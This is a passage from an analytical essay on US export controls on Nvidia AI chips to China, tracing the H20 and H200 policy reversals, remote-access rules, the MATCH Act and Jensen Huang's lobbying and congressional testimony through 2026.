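Leicht warns about this kind of reasoning. Leicht describes the 2022 controls as an attempt to stop China from developing frontier AI while leaving its wider economy alone. Banning an inference chip also targets the use of AI, which China wants to spread through every industry. Beijing could reasonably conclude that Washington now means to slow China's growth, and retaliate with sabotage, a state-run AI programme or limits on critical minerals. An administration that thinks America is winning might prefer to sell the chips and avoid that risk.

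Most of the replies on ChinaTalk miss this point because they focus on how the H20 helps China and barely address how Beijing would respond to a ban. McGuire came closest, arguing that America has "escalation dominance" because if China withheld rare earths, Washington could cut off the TSMC-made chips used in BYD's cars and Xiaomi's phones.

McGuire had praised a new rule that extended export restrictions to subsidiaries majority-owned by blacklisted companies. By April 2026, Schneider was writing that Washington had wound the rule down after Beijing escalated over rare earths. McGuire could say that America had more leverage and chose not to use it, but Leicht's warning about retaliation held up.

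The argument is weaker for the H20 itself. Chinese agencies publicly warned against the chip within weeks of Washington allowing sales again, and a government that saw a ban as an attack on its economy would be unlikely to do that. Leicht also offers a strong argument against his own case. China won't export many Huawei chips while it is short of them at home, and every H20 it imports could free a comparable Huawei chip for sale abroad. Schneider similarly told CFR that, for now, China can offer other countries its models but not the chips to run them.

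### Renting chips instead of selling them

Heim's alternative was to let Chinese companies rent computing power from American cloud providers, which he noted was already "perfectly legal". American companies would still make money, and Washington could cut off a customer linked to the military. But once a chip is in a Chinese data centre, nobody outside can tell who is using it.

Leicht liked the idea but doubted that it would satisfy Beijing. A government that expects its economy to run on AI will not want to depend on foreign data centres that someone else can switch off. Chinese companies were more willing to rely on them. Grunewald describes how Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company with close ties to China, bought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia servers to rent to Alibaba and others.

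Washington then restricted renting too. A BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from using remote access to get around the limits on shipping chips. A week earlier, Patel, Doug and colleagues had defended remote access in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (2026) on much the same grounds as Heim, adding that it let the US monitor what Chinese labs were doing. They preferred tighter controls on chipmaking equipment.

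### Memory and chipmaking equipment

Washington can restrict finished chips, the memory that goes into them, or the machines that make both. Miller explained that each restriction hurts the seller and helps the seller's customers elsewhere. If ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines, can't sell to China, TSMC faces less competition. American AI companies benefit in the same way if Nvidia can't sell there.

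Heim thought it made sense for the chip controls to be "the first ones to fall", because selling China a chip does less lasting damage than helping it make better ones. In China's position, he would have asked for high-bandwidth memory before H20s. Beijing did ask for the memory in the 2025 trade talks.

SemiAnalysis's figures show why. Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei could make over five million 910Cs in 2026 with enough memory, but at most 300,000 without it. The difference is several times the million H20s under debate. The memory controls also started badly. Samsung shipped seven million stacks to China in the month between their announcement and enforcement, enough for almost 900,000 910Cs at eight stacks each. Huawei has since turned to its own memory, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026).

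China's ability to make enough memory depends partly on the equipment it can buy. In April 2026 Schneider asked whether chip exports were "a red herring". He wrote that despite the drama over Nvidia's sales, the administration had done almost nothing to tighten controls on equipment, though Chinese factories could not produce even their current output without foreign machines. He also noted that chip exports at least benefit Nvidia and AMD, while equipment exports help nobody in the West except the equipment makers.

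Of Schneider's two concerns, imported chips add compute immediately, while chipmaking machines add it over years of production. Someone who shares Heim's view that the next few years could be decisive therefore still has reason to care about chip sales.

Schneider favoured the MATCH Act (the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act), a bill in Congress that would

- apply equipment controls to China as a whole, instead of to named companies;
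- restrict the servicing of machines already installed there; and
- extend American controls to foreign equipment makers if their governments don't adopt matching rules in time.

The deadline for allies is 150 days, 葉 (2026) reports in *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*. It addresses a weakness that Patel and colleagues found. Japan and the Netherlands often matched American controls six months late or never, which gave Chinese companies time to stockpile equipment.

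Allies object to the pressure, and Germany, France and four other EU countries opposed the bill at a trade ministers' meeting on 30 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), which cites Politico. ASML gets about a fifth of its sales from China, and JPMorgan estimates that the proposed controls could cut its 2028 revenue by 10%. In early December the bill's supporters were trying to attach it to the annual defence bill before Congress left for the holidays.

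Schneider hoped legislation would also reduce the risk of Chinese retaliation, because Trump could tell Xi that the decision wasn't his. The White House has already told European officials that the bill is Congress's initiative, but 葉 reports that they remain angry. Beijing has less reason than Brussels to accept that excuse.

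## Lobbying and the policy reversals, April 2025 to December 2026

In 2025 the Trump administration banned the H20, allowed it again and then approved the much more powerful H200, each time without first publishing a rule. It imposed the ban by letter, lifted it by granting licences, and announced the H200's approval on social media. Decisions made this way are quick to reverse, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had good access to the president who made them.

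### The April letter

Until April 2025 Nvidia needed no licence to sell the H20 in China. The letter of 9 April required one for exports of the chip to China or to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent there, according to Nvidia's securities filing, which TipRanks quotes. The letter also covered any other Nvidia chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, link speed or a combination of the two.

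The 2023 rule had left those two properties unlimited, so the letter did much of what Venkat Somala and IFP were asking for, but it bound only the company that received it. Fortune (2025) reported that AMD's comparable chip, the MI308, came under the controls too. Lennart Heim, citing the *Financial Times*, put the new memory bandwidth limit at 1.4 terabytes per second, about a third of the H20's. Nvidia could still have designed a chip below that limit and sold it without a licence. Heim expected such a chip to use the cheaper memory found in graphics cards.

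The government told Nvidia that it was worried about the H20 ending up in a Chinese supercomputer, and IFP's legal argument was based on the same risk. On 14 April the government added that the requirement would last indefinitely. Nvidia then announced a $5.5 billion charge for H20 inventory and purchase commitments, and its shares fell almost 7% in after-hours trading. According to Nvidia (2025), the final charge was $4.5 billion, and the company had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the letter stopped sales.

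### The 15% deal

Over the following weeks, Huang criticised the policy while flattering the president (Nusca, 2025, *Nvidia CEO blasts Trump policy, then praises Trump's vision*). Huang also told investors that American companies were in effect shut out of a Chinese AI market worth $50 billion.

In July, Huang announced in Beijing that Washington had approved H20 shipments. Geopolitechs' *China's Mixed Reactions to the H20 Ban Lift* reports that AMD had received the same assurance for the MI308. But the April licence requirement stayed in force. Heim explained in ChinaTalk's August 2025 episode that the government had only granted licences, reportedly on 8 August. Washington could therefore stop sales again by refusing the next application.

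Trump said he and Huang had haggled over the price. He had asked for 20% of sales, Huang had said "Would you make it 15%?", and they settled. Trump compared the export ban to a "restrictive covenant", a term from property law, and said he was giving Nvidia a release from it.

Schneider thought Trump was talking like a landlord, treating access to AI as "just another real estate deal" after calling the technology crucial to the country's future. Schneider would have asked China for something in return, such as less pressure on the Philippines. Even the money could have served a security purpose, he said, if it had gone toward drones for Taiwan or helping BIS track smuggled chips.

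Heim objected to the principle as well as the price. The United States had told other countries, including allies that disliked its chip controls, that they were for national security, and he argued that taking a 15% share of sales made them look like a trade measure. "I don't think national security is for sale here," he said. But he would have accepted H20 sales in exchange for a good enough security concession, which was softer than his remark in the same episode that the chip should not be sold.

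Neither of them could establish whether the H20 had been part of the trade talks with China. American officials had said before a round of talks in London that it was not negotiable, later accounts contradicted one another, and China denied it had been included. If it wasn't, Washington gave up leverage without trying to use it.

Trump also said he might allow a version of Blackwell with 30–50% less performance. Heim considered that a trivial reduction, because chips improve so quickly that even at half performance, Blackwell would be two or three times as good as Huawei's best chip. He said the chip would have to be about seven times worse to make a real difference.

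### Why Nvidia's customers stayed quiet

Chris Miller was puzzled that Nvidia was almost the only company arguing loudly about the H20. American cloud providers and AI labs had reason to object because they compete with the Chinese companies that wanted the chip, but most said nothing, with Anthropic the main exception.

Heim said these companies were afraid to speak out because most of them depend on Nvidia for scarce chips, and "if you speak out against them, Jensen's going to get you". He said many conversations with people at the companies had confirmed that this was part of their thinking. Anthropic could speak out because it was moving to chips from Google and Amazon. Schneider gave the same account in December 2025 and again in April 2026, when he noted that Huang had denied any such retaliation on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast.

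In that interview with Patel, Huang said that Nvidia fills orders in the order it receives them and never sells to the highest bidder, though it might serve another customer first if a buyer's data centre isn't ready. That exception leaves Nvidia some discretion, which could worry customers, but neither Heim nor Schneider named a company that Nvidia had punished. Some evidence also points against such punishment. Patel mentioned reports that Nvidia had invested $10 billion in Anthropic, its most outspoken critic in the industry, and Huang said he was delighted to be an investor.

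Huang's denial and Heim's account could both be true, because fear can keep companies quiet even if Nvidia never retaliates. Some companies did speak up. Schneider said that by December 2025, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business were backing the GAIN Act, a bill that would require chipmakers to meet American demand before selling to China.

### Beijing's warnings

The Chinese government responded to the H20's return with suspicion. About a week after the July announcement, the Ministry of State Security warned the public about spying through foreign-made chips. Ten days later the Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia's representatives and accused the company of building in a "kill switch" that could disable the chips remotely. On 9 August state television ran a report on possible backdoors in the H20, citing work by Tim Fist, an American researcher who had been a guest on ChinaTalk.

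Beijing had already tried to discourage use of the H20 more quietly, through official guidance on energy efficiency. The guidance set a target of 0.5 trillion operations per second per watt, and the H20 performs 0.37 trillion. That measure counts only arithmetic, which is the H20's weak point. Heim said that the chip was far more efficient than Huawei's at running models, and that Chinese companies had ignored the guidance anyway.

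Miller offered three explanations for the warnings and thought that all of them might be partly right:

- **Real suspicion.** Congress was debating the Chip Security Act, which would require chips to report their location, and this had alarmed China's security services.
- **Protecting Huawei.** Officials feared that the H20 would take sales from domestic chips and wanted private companies to buy fewer of them.
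- **Pressure on Nvidia.** If Beijing made access to its market uncertain, Nvidia might lobby Washington for further concessions, such as an end to the ban on high-bandwidth memory.

Heim thought the suspicion rested partly on a misunderstanding. The bill's supporters wanted to find out whether chips sold to countries such as Malaysia were ending up in China, and knowing the location of a chip sold openly to China would be of little use. Schneider added that Chinese ministries disagree among themselves, just as American agencies do, so the warnings may not have been part of a plan. He also saw a tactic in them, because selling chips that Beijing claims not to want looks like less of a concession and is therefore easier to defend in Washington.

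### Whether Chinese demand persisted

Schneider was confident that the warnings would not matter much. "The demand is not going anywhere," he said, and Alibaba would not stop buying because of them. He estimated that $10–15 billion of demand was waiting.

This was wrong as a forecast of H20 sales. Nvidia reported no H20 sales to customers in China for the quarter that ended in July 2025, but that is weak evidence because the licences came only in August. Fortune reported that sales of all Nvidia products billed to China fell to $2.8 billion that quarter, from $3.7 billion a year earlier. For the next quarter, which was a fairer test, Colette Kress, then Nvidia's finance chief, put H20 sales at about $50 million. Nvidia had sold about 90 times as much in a quarter before the ban. Kress said that large orders had never materialised because of geopolitics and growing competition in China.

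Schneider underestimated Beijing's willingness to go beyond warnings. In September 2025, TechCrunch reported that China had told its technology companies they could not buy Nvidia's AI chips, a report Mueller cites in *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder*. When the licences were announced, Rhodium Group had seen that a plan to keep China dependent on American technology conflicted with Beijing's drive for self-reliance. Miller had also raised the possibility that Nvidia would win over Washington and then be turned away by China.

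The companies still wanted Nvidia's chips. They kept renting them abroad, and some bought smuggled ones. In late 2026, the journalist Jing Yang explained why the Chinese labs DeepSeek and Moonshot had more money than they could spend on compute (Leong 2026, *Nvidia, Jensen Huang & China Chip Smuggling Explained with Jing Yang*). Schneider had correctly predicted what Alibaba would want but misjudged what Beijing would let it buy.

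### The H200 and the 25% charge

On 3 December 2025 Huang spoke at CSIS, a Washington think tank. Schneider later called it "unforgivable" that the host, former deputy defence secretary John Hamre, had not asked directly about export controls. By Schneider's count, Huang had appeared on more than fifteen podcasts of an hour or longer since October 2022, and the subject came up on almost none of them. Around the same time as the CSIS event, Huang met Trump and Republican senators, according to ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026).

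Trump announced on 8 December that he would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200. Earlier that day a federal prosecutor in Texas had publicised an operation that intercepted $160 million worth of smuggled H100s and H200s.

Like the H100, the H200 is far above the 2023 rule's upper limit, so BIS would normally have refused a licence. In January 2026 the government began reviewing H200 applications one by one instead, subject to security conditions. One condition was adequate supply in the United States. Nvidia also had to route the chips through America, where the government collected a 25% tariff, as Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) describes. This probably made the charge easier to defend legally than the August deal, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports but allows tariffs on imports.

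The administration defended the sales as "strategic obsolescence," in which China would get powerful but older chips while America kept the newest. ETO's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* notes that the H200 was two product generations behind. The H20 was too, but the H200 does arithmetic 6.7 times faster and is good at training as well as inference.

### Alperovitch's objections

Dmitri Alperovitch, of the Silverado Policy Accelerator, a Washington think tank, called the decision "a disaster" in ChinaTalk's emergency episode on it. He compared it to selling supercomputers to the Soviet Union in the 1970s.

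His most specific argument was that having the chips inside China would help its military and intelligence agencies, which can't put classified data on a foreign cloud. Chinese companies could already use Nvidia chips in Malaysia, but once the chips are in China, the state can take them from private companies. Schneider agreed that this was the best reason for Beijing to want chips inside the country, since training abroad was only slightly inconvenient. He later cited CSET researchers who had found Chinese military purchase orders for Nvidia hardware. Those orders show that the military wants the chips, but not that it has taken any from Alibaba or Tencent.

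Alperovitch also argued that the sale undermined the ban on high-bandwidth memory, since every H200 contains that memory. He had heard that officials were discussing looser rules on chipmaking equipment too, and feared that one concession would lead to the next. American government agencies had told him they couldn't get enough chips for inference.

Like Heim in August, Alperovitch complained that Washington had received nothing in return. He said China hadn't even asked for the H200, and that Trump approved it, although most of the administration opposed it, because Huang kept badgering him, calling "almost daily, it seems". He also credited Huang with killing the GAIN Act. Schneider said Huang had "delivered twice now", which he took as proof that a chief executive can change policy by spending enough time on the phone. Reuters also reported that the change followed months of lobbying by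 Huang, but the claims about daily calls and other officials' opposition rest on Alperovitch's account.

Some of what he said was wrong or overstated. He claimed that DeepSeek had built its model on H100s, which "until recently, were not restricted", but the H100 had been restricted since 2022, and DeepSeek reported using H800s. He also predicted that compute would "now flow into China", though he also noted that Beijing planned to limit H200 imports. Schneider joked that China's Ministry of State Security might save the day by deciding the chips were a CIA plot.

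### The case for the sale

In the comments under the episode, one reader objected that trade with China is not zero-sum and that competition strengthens American companies. Another wrote that if selling the H200 was enough to lose the AI race, America deserved to lose it. Someone replied, "But why take the chance?" Schneider apparently wrote in a response on ChinaTalk that he was less keen than Alperovitch on slowing China's economic growth.

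Milton Mueller, who directs the Internet Governance Project, makes a fuller case, arguing that controls push Chinese companies towards local suppliers and so create the rival that Washington fears. He adds that the government has to keep extending the controls to more of the digital economy for them to work. The restrictions on renting chips, introduced four years after the first limits on selling them, fit that description well. His evidence that controls create a rival is more ambiguous. He cites the $47 billion fund that China launched for its chip industry in May 2024, but Nvidia was selling the H20 freely in China at the time. Beijing was paying for self-sufficiency even while it could buy American chips, as Alperovitch said it would.

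The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, quoted Chris McGuire calling the decision "a transformational moment for U.S. technology policy" but thought its importance would depend on what the administration did next.

Deliveries turned out to be small, though Nvidia has published no count. In November 2026, Erich Grunewald estimated that 40,000 H200s had been delivered. Their combined arithmetic speed equals that of about 270,000 H20s, well short of the million H20s that had worried Heim. The estimate may be too low. AsiaOne reported that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter to 25 October 2026, a figure released six days after Grunewald's. For 40,000 chips, that would be $60,000 each, far more than an H200 normally costs, although the revenue may include whole servers.

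### Huang's resignation and the end of shipments

Huang kept up the campaign in 2026. He joined Trump's delegation to a summit in Beijing at the last minute, boarding Air Force One at a refuelling stop in Alaska, according to China AI Dispatch's *The Boarding*.

The lobbying came under scrutiny in November, after Huang admitted to an affair with an executive at Megaspeed, the Singapore company that rented Nvidia chips to Alibaba. Citing the *New York Times*, Grunewald writes that the US government suspects the executive of being a Chinese spy. Huang later told senators that he had not believed she was a spy and had never given her confidential information. Grunewald also writes that Nvidia's top lawyer had contacted the Commerce Department officials investigating Megaspeed to ask what was going on.

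Huang resigned that month and returned 11 days later at Trump's request, ABC News reports. In between, on 16 November, the government issued new export rules, and the BIS restriction on renting chips to Chinese companies took effect three days later. On 17 November Nvidia set up a board committee on national security and export controls, and Kress announced the halt to licensed shipments. Nvidia's sales forecast for the next quarter included no such shipments. This time the company had stopped the sales itself. Washington had not withdrawn its approval, as Betz (2026) points out in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*.

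In August 2025 Schneider said that personal dynamics around Trump, such as Huang "saying the wrong thing", would probably matter more than estimates of Huawei's output. This was a good guess about how the policy would move, but he and Miller were less accurate about Congress. Miller saw no domestic constituency for tighter controls, and Schneider joked that it consisted of "weirdos with tech national security podcasts". By December 2026 the leaders of both parties on the Senate Banking Committee supported tighter controls.

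### Huang before Congress

On 1 December Huang gave a closed-door interview to members of two House committees. "National security must set the boundaries," he wrote in his opening statement (Stanciuc, 2026, *Jensen Huang tells Congress 'national security must set the boundaries'*). He argued that within those boundaries America is stronger when its companies compete, and that a total ban would speed up China's own chip industry. According to Combs (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang delivers opening statement at first US congressional hearing*, he expressed a "firm belief" that Nvidia had broken no US laws.

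In May 2025, Jensen Huang said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips to China. He later admitted to lawmakers that it had happened, according to *Jensen Huang admits NVIDIA AI chips were shipped to China* (Dent, 2026).

The Senate Banking Committee questioned Huang in public two days later. Its Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said he would demand that Nvidia preserve all its records on the matter. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, accused Huang of lying to the public and investors to justify sales to China. She also asked "why our government let him do that", according to *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026).

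In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) said he "did not see clearly enough, until recently, NVIDIA's place in geopolitics". He listed new compliance posts and software to detect smuggling, but said that no company could stop smuggling alone. His central denial was narrow. He said he believed that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it *believed* was diverting them to China, which leaves open what Nvidia should have suspected.

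Huang also told the senators that America should always get the most advanced chips first, and more of them than any other country. The GAIN Act, which Alperovitch said Huang had killed a year earlier, would have written much the same priority into law. In his written testimony, Huang did not mention the H200 or say whether Nvidia would resume shipping it to China.
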